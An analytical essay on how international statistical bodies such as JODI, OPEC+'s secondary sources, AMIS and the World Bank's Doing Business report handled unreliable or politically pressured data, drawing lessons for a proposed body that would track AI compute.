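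Each country sends its form to an organisation it already belongs to. In the manual's examples, Saudi Arabia reports to OPEC, Norway to the IEA, the Philippines to APEC and Egypt to the United Nations. An OPEC member therefore never has to give its figures directly to the IEA, the consumers' agency. Each organisation checks its members' data and passes it to the IEF, which checks it again and converts it into common units. JODI updates the free database around the 20th of each month.

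Many of the checks are arithmetic. The figures for separate products should fit the reported total, and closing stocks minus opening stocks should equal the reported change. Suppose a country produces 100 units of oil, imports 10, exports 60 and adds 5 to its stocks. It should have used about 45 units, so a reported demand of 70 needs explaining. Small gaps are expected because the short form leaves out some flows. The longer form, the IEA's *Extended JODI Oil Questionnaire* (2018), includes a similar test. It defines a "statistical difference" as calculated demand minus observed demand. According to JODI, staff also compare monthly figures with annual data and with other national and outside sources where these exist.

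However, JODI treats national data as authoritative, and none of its partner organisations may alter a figure they doubt. They can ask the country for clarification and warn readers by colouring the cell. Blue means the figure compares reasonably well with other evidence, yellow means the reader should check the notes, purple means checking is still under way, and white means nobody has assessed the figure. A dash marks data that a country did not report.

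### Marks for the reporters

Twice a year JODI publishes a table that grades every participating country on three measures, with a smiling face for "good":

| Measure | Good | Fair | Lowest grade | Countries rated good, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability: how many of six monthly forms arrived | 6 | 4 or 5 | Under 4 | 61 of 118 (52%) |
| Timeliness: how many arrived within two months of the end of the month they cover | 6 | 4 or 5 | Under 4 | 46 (39%) |
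| Completeness: how much of the data on production, demand and stocks they contained | Over 90% | 60–90% | Under 60% | 52 (44%) |

IEA and OECD countries have a tighter limit of 40 days. The three measures are easy to apply because none requires judging whether a number is true. A country that sent invented figures for all 42 cells on time would therefore earn three smiling faces.

Officials can raise the grades with a country that has stopped reporting. Kearney (2018) showed participants their own records in *JODI-Gas Data in Participating Countries*, a presentation at a training workshop in Beirut. According to its slide, Angola was attending its second workshop and had sent no gas data since April 2017. Outsiders can use the grades too. Researchers at the University of Toronto used them to judge whether the G8 governments had kept a 2006 commitment on JODI.

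However, the scheme is flawed because it marks a country that sends nothing for a whole year "n.a." (not assessable) instead of giving it the lowest grade. That country therefore looks better in the table than one that sent three forms out of six.

### How much of the market JODI covers

The usual claim that JODI covers 90 per cent of the oil market refers to the countries that take part, and a country can take part without sending any data. In the second half of 2025, 18 of the 118 participants were marked "n.a.", including Iran, Libya, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. China, Russia and Brazil received no "good" grades. According to JODI, the number of countries with a good grade for sustainability fell from 72 to 61 in a year.

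Fewer countries also seem to be sending the newest figures. In a 2010 joint statement, reproduced in Thomasnet's *Heads of JODI review progress since 11th IEF Ministerial*, the partner organisations said that over 70 countries were sending them on average, up from 60 in 2008 and almost none at the start. In 2026, 43 countries had supplied January's oil figures when JODI's *Oil & Gas Data Review* (2026) appeared in March. The number was 49 for March's figures and 47 for May's. The cut-off dates may differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

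Growth in oil demand has also moved to countries that report less. In December 2024 the IEF acknowledged that its data covered a smaller share of the world market than it had 20 years earlier, as demand rose outside the OECD. The worst gap is in data on stocks, the oil that countries hold in storage. Analysts watch stocks closely because they fall when the world uses more oil than it produces. An IEF report (2024) found that official stock figures in the growing economies outside the OECD are often underreported.

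China, the most important case, does not report its oil stocks, according to BOE Report, a trade news site. Analysts at the satellite company Kayrros instead estimated that China had added 73 million barrels to onshore storage since the start of one year. OECD countries added 40 million between January and July.

The longest study of JODI's reporting, *Evaluating Global Oil Data Reporting Consistency and Stability* (Sahroni, Alfaris and colleagues, March 2026), recorded whether each country had sent oil data for each month from 2002 to 2025. On average, 77.9 per cent had. Seventy-five countries reported in at least 80 per cent of months, and 27 in fewer than half. The study did not test the data's accuracy, and it gives China a perfect score despite the gap in its stock data.

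Sahroni and colleagues also argue that major producers report less after a crisis, and they compare averages before and after 2008, 2014, 2020 and 2022. Their comparison does not show this for the earlier crises. Weighting each pair of averages by the number of months always gives the same overall figure, 0.88, so each "after" period must run to the end of the data. A producer that stopped reporting in 2019 therefore also lowers the average for the years "after 2008". The major producers have reported less since 2022, however, sending data about 66 per cent of the time, down from about 92 per cent before.

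Some of these countries clearly know how to complete the form. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar each have a single gap of 82 months in the study, so they must have reported every month from 2002 until they stopped. Neither had resumed by the end of 2025. Qatar still appears in the 2026 gas figures, so a shortage of statisticians probably doesn't explain its gap.

These absences mattered in 2026, when ships could not use the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. The IEF's *Monthly Oil & Gas Data Review* (2026) reported that crude production in May was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia's production fell by 2.6 million and Kuwait's by 1.8 million, which accounts for the whole drop. To JODI's credit, both governments disclosed these losses within weeks. But the total includes only countries that have reported every month since January 2020, so it leaves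 out the Emirates, Qatar and Iran, which are also on the Gulf, and does not measure the world's loss.

JODI also makes its own mistakes. Its March 2026 monthly review described how crude stocks had changed "in August", and the May review repeated the sentence with the same numbers. The slip is small, but a reader who spots it will wonder whether anyone checks the rest of the review.

### Did the figures calm prices?

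JODI was created to make oil prices steadier, and there is little evidence that it did. Oil rose to nearly $150 a barrel in July 2008 and fell below $40 by January 2009, more than three years after the database became public. This swing does not prove that JODI was useless, because a global financial crisis caused much of the fall and nobody knows what prices would have done without the database.

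Official figures can matter to traders. Rousse and Sévi studied the American government's weekly release of oil stocks, which they describe as the "market mover" in US oil futures. They found unusual trading in the two hours before the release when stocks turned out higher than forecast, which is consistent with some traders having the number early. JODI's figures are monthly and arrive weeks after the month they cover, so their effect on prices is probably much weaker. There seems to be no comparable study of them.

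### Figures that states choose to send

Critics complain that JODI publishes whatever governments choose to send. The trade journalist Treanor wrote in *Return of the Jodi?* (2008) that the initiative had failed to impress. Robertson wrote in *Jodi shines light on the oil market* (2016) that everyone likes transparency, but not everyone likes to share data. McNally (2017), an oil analyst, called JODI a great step forward but thought its analytical value was limited because it had no built-in analysis tools and restricted how much users could download. He also complained that the data for individual countries was incomplete.

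JODI's defenders can reply that showing gaps is better than hiding them. A private estimate of world oil stocks looks complete because the analyst has filled the gaps with guesses. JODI's table shows which governments have reported a figure and which have not, so analysts know where to look with satellites. Outsiders can also check official figures, for example by comparing a government's reported exports with the tankers leaving its ports, and ask the government to explain any mismatch.

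People with other sources of data also use JODI. OPEC's *Global oil inventory developments* bases its estimates of oil stocks outside the OECD mainly on JODI, along with other official sources. OPEC and the IEA both collect data for JODI, although OPEC and its allies stopped using the IEA's estimates in a separate dispute.

The reply is convincing about completeness, since a table that openly shows its gaps is useful. It is much weaker on correctness, because a false figure looks the same as a true one unless somebody checks it against outside evidence. Stewart, another analyst, found JODI's oil data useful but uneven and asked for a systematic, independent evaluation of its quality. JODI's coloured cells provide some assessment of quality, but the organisations that collect the data make that assessment themselves.

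### What would carry over to AI

A trial round would suit AI compute well. A new body could invite cloud operators, developers and governments to complete a very short form for two or three quarters, and publish only the names of those who replied. The form might cover the number of H100-equivalents installed in each country, their power draw, and how many the owner uses and how many it rents out. The trial should be much shorter than JODI's, which lasted four and a half years, because ownership of AI compute is shifting quickly and the form might be out of date by the end of such a long trial.

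Like JODI, the body could pair provisional figures with corrected ones and build arithmetic checks into its reporting form. For chips, the opening count plus deliveries, minus retirements and sales, should equal the closing count. The body could also share trial results only with contributors, as JODI did with gas. This restriction conflicts with the statistical principle of equal access, so it should end when the trial does.

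Reporting through existing organisations could help with the hardest relationship in AI, between China and the United States. Both take part in JODI and belong to APEC, which collects oil and gas figures on JODI's forms, according to APEC's *Monthly Data*. Their compute data could appear in the same table without either country having to send it to the other's preferred institution. However, JODI's failed working group is a warning that organisations find it hard to give up definitions they already use, so it would be easier to agree on what counts as an AI chip before anyone starts collecting data.

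Public grades would suit compute, where every reporter must submit a form each quarter. For incidents, the body could grade whether each company filed a report or confirmed on time that it had none. In both cases, it should give the lowest grade to any reporter that submits nothing.

Other parts of JODI work only because its reporters are states. In each country, an authority that can usually compel companies to answer collects the oil figures and passes them to JODI. In 2006 Saudi Arabia required oil exporters to report even small volumes, and the Philippines could imprison an executive for two years if a company refused. No such system exists for AI chips, so either governments would have to build one or the international body would have to approach the companies itself.

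Norway's experience gives some support to the second option. Its statistical office had the power to demand data but did not use it for sales of petroleum products. Distributors covering more than 95 per cent of domestic consumption reported voluntarily, because the industry wanted the statistics and regarded the office as independent and competent. But the office dealt with a few companies in one small country. A good national system can also be fragile, as in France, where oil reporting depended on a single person.

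A national total also protects individual companies' data. The Philippine energy department released only industry-wide data to keep the trust of those who supplied it, and after deregulation it could combine data from 186 new companies with data from the original three. AI compute has far fewer owners, and in a country with one large operator, the national total would be that operator's figure.

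The rule against altering data would work badly for AI companies. An international organisation defers to a government's official statistics because governments are its members and it depends on their consent, but a company has no such claim. If a frontier developer's own number were final, users would reasonably doubt it because nobody independent had checked it. The body could instead publish the reported number unchanged, with an independent estimate next to it.

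Much of the pressure that JODI's grades put on governments is political. Ministers asked for the data and heads of government promised to support it, so their officials have to explain a bad grade. A chief executive would feel similar pressure only if customers, investors or regulators read the grades and acted on them. Even governments can ignore the pressure, as the Emirates and Qatar did for nearly seven years.

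## Why did oil producers stop accepting the consumers' figures?

A government that sends JODI a poor figure risks little more than a bad grade, but a production figure can cost an OPEC member money because OPEC gives each member a crude oil production quota. It has done so since March 1982, according to the Reuters columnist Kemp. OPEC+, a larger group that adds Russia, Kazakhstan and other allies, also sets quotas. For years these producers judged who was keeping to them partly on estimates from the IEA, the consumers' agency, but they stopped in March 2022. Most of their complaints were about the IEA's forecasts and recommendations, and few were about its estimates of their production.

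### Why OPEC does not rely on its members' own figures

*OPEC Oil Production Data* (Mollet and Al Muhanna, 2018) explains that an OPEC member may overreport its production when it wants a higher quota, and underreport it when it wants to hide that it has exceeded its current quota. Outsiders cannot easily catch either, since only the producing country knows how much oil its wells produce.

In the 1980s OPEC tried auditors. MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988) reports that a Dutch firm was about to send teams to all 13 members at once and would report on their output every month. OPEC also began using outside estimates, known as secondary sources, during that decade's disputes over false reports, according to a Reuters column that CNSS (2017) reposted. OPEC's monthly report still prints members' own figures in one table and the secondary sources' figures in another. When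 OPEC and its allies agreed in late 2016 to cut output, Saudi Arabia insisted on using the secondary sources' figures to judge compliance.

A secondary source works out production indirectly:

production = exports + domestic use + increase in stocks

Analysts estimate exports by counting tankers and assuming a standard load, such as 2 million barrels for a very large tanker, and by talking to port officials, oil ministries and traders. But Iranian tankers often switched off the transponders that broadcast their position. Domestic use is harder to estimate. Saudi power stations burned between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels a day, depending on the season, and the exact figure reached JODI two months late.

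OPEC averages the results, which hides large differences between them. Estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by up to 1.5 million barrels a day, or about 4.5 per cent of its production. Differences in definition can add to the gap. The IEA counted the output of two Nigerian fields as condensate, a very light liquid that falls outside the quotas, while another source, Energy Intelligence, counted it as crude.

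The estimates are also less independent than they look. Mollet and Al Muhanna, who work at a research centre in Riyadh, interviewed the sources and found that many consult one another before settling on a number. They describe the result as "something of an echo chamber". When analysts have consulted one another, their agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right.

Countries lobby the sources too. Before the 2016 agreement, Iraq gave them detailed data for each oil field to persuade them to raise their estimates to match its own, apparently to secure a higher starting point for any cuts. Iraq may well have been right about some of those fields. A data body should welcome such detail, but it should also ask why a reporter is providing it just before a negotiation.

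The average can affect how much oil a country must hold back, because countries that exceed their quotas promise to pump less later. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) reports that four such countries planned to hold back a combined 829,000 barrels a day in June 2026, including 669,000 by Kazakhstan. Lower estimates of Kazakhstan's past production would have reduced the amount it had to hold back.

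### The break with the IEA

On 30 March 2022, an OPEC+ technical committee led by Saudi and Russian chairmen voted unanimously to stop using the IEA's figures. The discussion took more than six hours, according to a Reuters report in Hart Energy. OPEC's ministers approved the change the next day and replaced the IEA's figures with those of two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy.

The reasons come from anonymous officials, one of whom said the IEA had "compromised their technical analysis to fit their narrative", according to both Argus Media's *IEA hits back after its data are ditched by Opec+* (2022) and S&P Global (2022). Argus and S&P were also secondary sources and stayed on the list, so they were reporting the removal of a competitor. The officials made three kinds of complaint, and the IEA can answer some better than others.

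One complaint was about past data. In February 2022 the IEA raised its estimate of world oil demand by nearly 800,000 barrels a day, or just under 1 per cent, after reassessing how much the petrochemical industries of China and Saudi Arabia had used since 2007. The higher estimate made the market look tighter and strengthened the argument that OPEC+ should pump more. Saudi Arabia disagreed with the reassessment. The IEA replied that stocks had for some time not matched what its supply and demand figures implied, and that the revision closed part of the gap.

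This is a good defence. If tanks are emptier than calculated, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and an agency that finds the error should correct it even at an awkward moment. Large revisions were also nothing new. Gault noted in 2016 that both OPEC and the IEA were still changing figures in the third year after first publishing them, and that the IEA had just revised oil consumption figures going back as far as 14 years. He added that the IEA did not explain its revisions. That criticism is fairer, because a producer who sees only the new number can easily suspect a motive.

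Producers also complained about an IEA forecast. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the IEA said that Russian output could fall by 3 million barrels a day from April. By early April it had fallen by less than 1 million. The IEA said it had relied on companies' announcements that they would stop buying Russian oil, and that it was keeping the estimate under review. Large trading houses had similarly forecast that Russian exports would fall by 2 to 3 million barrels a day. The IEA seemed by then to have greatly overestimated the fall, but this does not show that it had miscounted oil already produced.

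The remaining complaints were about policy. In 2021 the IEA had concluded that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 was incompatible with investment in new oil and gas projects. Its director, Fatih Birol, called the producers' decision to keep to a small increase in output "disappointing". The officials also accused the IEA of bias towards the United States, its biggest member and largest funder. The IEA said that politics had never affected its assessments. Correcting its data could not have settled the disagreement over whether the world should drill for more oil.

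Secondary sources are there to estimate how much oil OPEC+ countries have already pumped, and none of these examples was an error in such an estimate. Hart Energy's report calls the removal "largely symbolic", since the group could already choose which outside numbers to use when it assessed the market.

Still, the producers had reason to be suspicious. They could not watch the IEA's analysts at work, but they could see that the agency was asking for more oil and that its new figures supported the request. The statisticians' rule that separates data from advocacy exists partly to prevent such suspicion. An AI data body would face the same suspicion if it counted chips and also forecast when AI systems would become dangerous, or called for slower construction of data centres. A developer that disliked the forecast could use it as an excuse to reject the count. The body could avoid much of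 this by publishing the data and leaving the forecasts to others.

The IEA sensibly responded by making its monthly update on OPEC+ production, previously for subscribers, available to the public. Anyone could then compare its figures with the OPEC+ average, even if OPEC+ left the IEA out of that average.

Nor did the two sides stop talking. In February 2026 they held their sixteenth joint symposium on energy forecasts, as the IEF (2026) announced.

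### The change of 2025

On 3 February 2025, OPEC+ announced another change to the list, effective from 1 February. It dropped Rystad, which had been a source for less than three years, and the US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA). It replaced them with three data and consulting firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. In its statement, reproduced in SHANA's *OPEC* (2025), the group said only that the change followed "thorough analysis" by OPEC's secretariat.

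An OPEC+ source told Reuters that the EIA had not been communicating with the group about the information it required, and that politics had nothing to do with the decision. The US government did not immediately comment, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). The explanation is plausible, since a data provider that doesn't answer questions is hard to use. But President Trump had just called on OPEC to bring down oil prices, and outsiders could not check which reason mattered more. After Rystad's removal, its spokesperson told OGN News that the company valued its "long-standing commercial relationship with Opec" and that changing providers was common.

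That reply points to a weakness in the new list, which is that all its sources are commercial. When Mollet and Al Muhanna wrote in 2018, the six sources were two price-reporting agencies, a news agency, a consultancy and two public energy agencies, and they thought OPEC had been careful to balance the types. Argus Media now lists eight: Argus, Wood Mackenzie, S&P Global Platts, IHS Markit, Energy Intelligence, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. A firm that sells its services to oil producers has some reason not to annoy them, although no evidence has emerged that any of the eight skews its estimates. S&P Global also owns both Platts and IHS Markit, so two of the eight estimates in the average may come from one owner.

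### Who chooses the sources, and how to combine them

Removing a single source can make a large difference. In an invented example, six sources estimate a country's output at 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.6 million barrels a day, and its quota is 10.1 million.

| | All six sources | Without the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61.0 ÷ 6 = 10.17 million | 50.4 ÷ 5 = 10.08 million |
| Against the quota | about 67,000 barrels a day over | 20,000 barrels a day under |
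| Median | 10.1 million | 10.1 million |

The country pumps the same amount of oil in both columns. Under the mean, which OPEC uses, dropping one source moves the country from breaking its quota to keeping it. The median, the middle value when the estimates are put in order, stays at 10.1 million, so under that rule the country would gain nothing from the removal.

A median would therefore be the better rule for a body that expects pressure on its sources, but it can miss an outlier that is correct. If the analysts who estimated 10.6 million are right because they found a pipeline that the others missed, their estimate would move the mean a little towards the truth but leave the median unchanged. A body that uses a median should therefore publish every estimate behind it and investigate the outliers.

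The median also does not protect against someone who can choose the whole panel. If the country replaces the two highest sources with two that estimate 10.0 million, four of the six estimates are now 10.0 million, and so is the median. OPEC+ replaced two sources with three in 2025. There is no public evidence that it picked the new sources for their low numbers, but its statement omitted the comparison of old and new averages that would have ruled this out. A data body could publish both averages for a year whenever it changes its sources.

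Neither rule helps much if the people supplying the numbers share an interest in the result, as some banks did with the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR.

### An outside assessment of capacity

OPEC+ has since tried to bring in outsiders to assess how much each member could produce, which is a harder question. The answer matters for quotas because the group calculates each country's cut or increase from a baseline level. *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks* (Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had expanded their capacity and wanted higher quotas, while capacity in some African countries had declined. Angola had already left OPEC in a dispute over its target.

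OPEC+ asked three of its secondary sources to assess capacity in 2024, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq caught in OPEC+ tug-of-war as production capacity debate heats up*. In May 2025 it told OPEC's secretariat to design a new mechanism for the 2027 baselines, and ministers approved the design that November. *New OPEC+ quotas ignite spending surge* (Bousso, 2025) explains that capacity would mean the oil a country could bring into production within 90 days and sustain for a year. Each member's quota would be the same percentage of its capacity.

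Not everybody went through the same assessment:

| Members | Who assessed their capacity |
|---|---|
| 19 of the 22 members at the time | DeGolyer and MacNaughton, an American consultancy |
| Russia and Venezuela | An assessor from outside the United States |
| Iran | No outside assessor; it chose to use its average output over three months |

American sanctions on Russia, Venezuela and Iran explain the exceptions, but the figures are still hard to compare. Iran's number is an especially doubtful measure of capacity, since average output shows how much a country pumped rather than how much it could have pumped. Pravda.ru's *OPEC+ Audits*, a weak source, names the second assessor as Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing.

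The assessors were supposed to finish by September 2026. War in the Gulf delayed them until mid-November, and in early October some countries had still not sent their data, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans*. Even outside assessors depended on data from the countries they were assessing. The Emirates left OPEC+ in May, before the assessment was finished.

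Iraq rejected the OPEC review of its production capacity. A government spokesman put the assessed capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026), but the oil minister insisted that the country could reach 5.2 million. Earlier in the year, Iraq had threatened to leave OPEC if the figure was too low, but it later withdrew the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*.

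The IEA, which no longer had any part in the process, produced an estimate that supports the consultants' figure over Iraq's. Fakti's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity* gives the IEA's estimate of Iraq's sustainable capacity as 4.87 million barrels a day, 50,000 below the consultants' figure and 330,000 below Iraq's claim. The IEA and the consultants may have used some of the same evidence, but they have different clients and critics.

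Iraq's output figures also differed. For October 2026 it reported almost 4.9 million barrels a day to OPEC, while the secondary sources averaged 4.491 million and the IEA estimated 4.6 million. By its own figure, Iraq had broken its quota by more than outsiders thought. This fits Mollet and Al Muhanna's account of the incentives, since a high number helps during an argument about capacity, but it does not prove the number false. If all eight secondary sources gave an estimate, adding the IEA's would have raised the average by only about 12,000 barrels a day, so removing the IEA made little difference in this case.

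On 29 November 2026 OPEC+ endorsed the assessment "as a reference" for the 2027 baselines. Some countries wanted further talks with the consultants, which would run until the end of March 2027, according to Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). OPEC+ put off deciding the quotas themselves until June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad, called this "a decision not to decide" in Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*. The next day an Iraqi deputy prime minister said that Iraq was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026). The capacity his government had just claimed was 700,000 barrels a day lower.

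When ministers approved the mechanism, *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says* (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025) reported that the Saudi energy minister had called it the "most transparent" way of deciding production levels. However, Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* notes that the November statement gave neither the results for each country nor the names of those that objected. Letting a country challenge its figure is reasonable, because consultants make mistakes and the country knows its own fields. But if Iraq's figure rises in March, outsiders will need to see the old figure, the new one and the evidence for the change to judge whether it was a correction or a concession.

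Several independent estimates protect a figure only if the party being measured cannot remove any of them. No OPEC+ member could remove a source alone, because a committee of several countries agreed unanimously to each removal. This gives members some protection from each other, since Saudi Arabia, for example, has good reason to keep a source that shows Kazakhstan exceeding its quota. It protects outside users much less when the countries on the committee all want the same thing, as they did with the IEA. AI developers compete too, but they might all prefer a lower count of their chips if new rules applied above a certain size. They should be free to challenge an estimate of their compute with evidence, but somebody else should decide which estimates are used.

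Even that would protect the figure without making governments use it. Iraq could not replace the consultants on its own, but their figure for Iraq will not be used to set a quota until spring 2027 at the earliest.

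## Who should own, fund and run the body?

AI companies should not be able to choose the people who measure them, as OPEC+ countries do. The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, offer some protection. Under them, statistical agencies should publish useful figures impartially, explain their sources and methods, and choose those methods on strictly professional grounds. But a new body would still have to decide who appoints its head, who pays its staff and who may see a figure before the public does.

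### How AMIS handles China's grain stocks

The G20 created the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) after sharp rises in food prices. It began work in September 2011 and covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members include big exporters and importers: the G20 countries and seven others that matter in these markets, such as Ukraine and Egypt. It has a joint secretariat at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), with support from the World Bank, the OECD and others. FAO's *The Agricultural Market Information System* (2012) explains that AMIS is not a new international organisation. Within three months it had a public website with national data. JODI took far longer, but AMIS could build on grain figures that its partners already collected.

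Each member country appoints an official, called a focal point, to enter its figures on a password-protected page. Focal points can see only their own country's entries, and the secretariat reviews the data before publishing it. Market experts from the member countries meet separately from senior policymakers, who meet in the Rapid Response Forum when food supplies look at risk. An official who reports low stocks therefore doesn't have to negotiate over the consequences in the same meeting.

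The figures for China's stocks are the most difficult. According to *Differing Methods, Differing Outcomes*, a note by the consultancy World Perspectives, Beijing regards information about its maize stocks as protected on national security grounds. AMIS prints three world estimates side by side, from FAO-AMIS (which combines FAO data with information from the focal points), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the International Grains Council (IGC), an intergovernmental body. Below each world total, it gives the total without China. In September, AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) gave these forecasts for stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season, in million tonnes. The figures for China are the difference between the two totals.

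| | FAO-AMIS | USDA | IGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, world | 350.2 | 275.4 | 275.2 |
| Wheat, without China | 192.8 | 154.6 | 141.8 |
| Wheat, China | 157.4 | 120.8 | 133.4 |
| Maize, world | 315.3 | 281.2 | 293.3 |
| Maize, without China | 157.9 | 115.1 | 119.9 |
| Maize, China | 157.4 | 166.1 | 173.4 |

Readers can use the table to test how much of the disagreement is about China, which they could not do with world totals alone. For wheat, the FAO-AMIS total is about 75 million tonnes above USDA's, and China accounts for roughly half of the gap. For maize, leaving out China widens the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 34 to 43 million tonnes. Some of the disagreement over maize arises because the sources assign southern-hemisphere harvests to different seasons.

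The table does not show what China submitted, so readers cannot tell how far FAO's figure differs from the official one.

FAO has made large revisions to its estimates of China's cereal stocks in both directions. It raised them in 2001, and *Food Outlook* (2001) acknowledged that much higher estimates had been "available to the FAO Secretariat for some time". It cut them in February 2021. An FAO brief, reposted by the Ukrainian Grain Association, inferred that farmers had been feeding more maize to their animals, leaving less in storage, because maize imports were unexpectedly large, domestic prices were above world prices, and pork production had recovered quickly from swine fever. The trade article *Sharp drops in world cereal stocks foreseen* (2021) called the cut a "massive downward adjustment". World Perspectives puts it at more than 50 million tonnes and says that FAO usually gives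 more weight than USDA to data that UN members submit.

FAO was right to use prices and trade to correct a figure for stocks it could not inspect. The delay before 2001 is more worrying. FAO may have wanted confirmation, but a secretariat inside a UN agency also has reason to avoid contradicting a large member.

AMIS is more open about routine revisions. It announces its release dates for the whole year, and each issue shows how much FAO-AMIS has changed its forecasts for each country. In September 2026 it raised its forecast for the world wheat harvest by 4.2 million tonnes from July's figure and named the countries responsible for the change. Its footnotes also state which disputed territories its figures cover. Crimea, which the note describes as temporarily occupied, is counted in the Russian data rather than the Ukrainian data. An AI data body would need a similar note for Taiwan, which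 makes many of the world's advanced chips.

### How the World Bank changed its own ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report compared how easy countries' rules made it to run a company. It covered 133 economies in its first edition, in 2003, and 190 in its last, in 2019. The Bank stopped publishing it after staff reported irregularities in the data, and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Their findings are in Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

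In 2017 the Bank was asking its member states for more capital, and China was an important shareholder. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's ranking of 78th. The draft of the next edition put China 85th because countries with similar scores had improved faster. A manager sent the report to the printer on 16 October. The next day, aides to the Bank's president met the team and discussed how to improve China's position.

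They tried several changes to the method. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average, would also have raised other countries. A small group then looked for data points that it could plausibly question and change with the "least damage" elsewhere. It changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. This raised China's score by nearly one point and put it back at 78th.

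The 2020 edition had similar problems. Jordan led the draft list of most-improved countries, and a senior manager, Simeon Djankov, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also had the team ignore three Azerbaijani reforms and brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

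People still dispute who was responsible. The investigators concluded that Georgieva and Djankov, who was advising her in 2017, had pressured the team over China. Djankov denied any role in revising that edition, but the investigators did not believe him, citing emails and building access records. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board kept her on after a review that "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The investigators found no proof that the Bank's president had directly ordered improper changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

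The team's reasons for going along matter more to anyone designing a data body. Staff believed the orders about China came from the top of the Bank. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost their right to live in the United States if the Bank had not renewed those contracts. When staff thought a late change of method broke the rules, they could not point to a written rule against it. The Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained* reports that Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned the rankings in January 2018 and resigned twelve days later. The issue then faded until another whistleblower came forward in 2020.

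The Bank also sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their *Doing Business* results. This was a conflict of interest because a better ranking made the Bank's advice look effective, even if nobody had asked for a favour. Most of the employees the investigators interviewed raised this problem.

The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* in September 2021, saying that trust in its research was "vital". It has set written procedures for the replacement, *Business Ready*, keeps an audit trail of changes to the data, and publishes raw data that outsiders can use to reproduce the results. Governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the World Bank uses their answers only to check those of private experts. It also no longer gives each economy an overall score, which is a particularly good change because less than one extra point had moved China up seven places in the old ranking.

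These changes may not be enough. *From Doing Business to B-READY* warns that the new report could repeat many of the old one's flaws. Governments may also still put pressure on the private experts the report relies on, a problem Djankov had raised about Azerbaijan. An AI data body would have the same problem if it asked a cloud operator's suppliers to check that operator's figures.

### How Greece prosecuted its chief statistician

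EU governments report their budget deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government revised the reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent of gross domestic product, and the forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. Eurostat published a figure of 13.6 per cent for 2009 the following April and 15.4 per cent in November 2010, more than four times the original forecast. The recession caused part of the increase, but bad accounting had hidden much of the deficit.

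Eurostat had doubted Greek figures for years. After an earlier large revision in 2004, the European Commission proposed giving Eurostat powers to audit national accounts, but the member states refused. They changed their minds only after the crisis began. A July 2010 regulation let Eurostat's staff examine the accounts of central government, local government and social security funds when they saw a significant risk that the data were wrong. States that own a data body may therefore resist effective checks until a false figure has done serious damage. The founders of an AI body should agree on its powers before anyone knows whose figures will be embarrassing.

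Greece also created an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF official, became its head in August 2010 and sent Eurostat the deficit figure of 15.4 per cent, which Eurostat accepted without reservation. Greek prosecutors later charged him with inflating the deficit. He was never convicted of that, but in 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without first submitting them to ELSTAT's board for approval. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2018.

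Under the European statistical code, the head of a statistical office alone decides which methods it uses, what it publishes and when. The court punished Georgiou for doing what the code requires. An AI data body's charter should state that the board has no vote on individual figures. The body's staff also need legal protection. UN and OECD officials generally have immunity for their official acts, but a company can sue an industry association's employees over a published figure it dislikes.

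### Rules for an AI data body

The founders could write the following rules into the charter:

| Decision | Rule | Effect on reporters' trust | Effect on users' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board, and with what votes? | Equal votes for reporters and users, under an independent chair | Users cannot impose a costly form on them alone | Reporters cannot block awkward questions alone |
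| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | Majorities of both groups, for one fixed term; dismissal only for misconduct, with published reasons | The head is acceptable to them | The head can offend a large reporter and keep the job |
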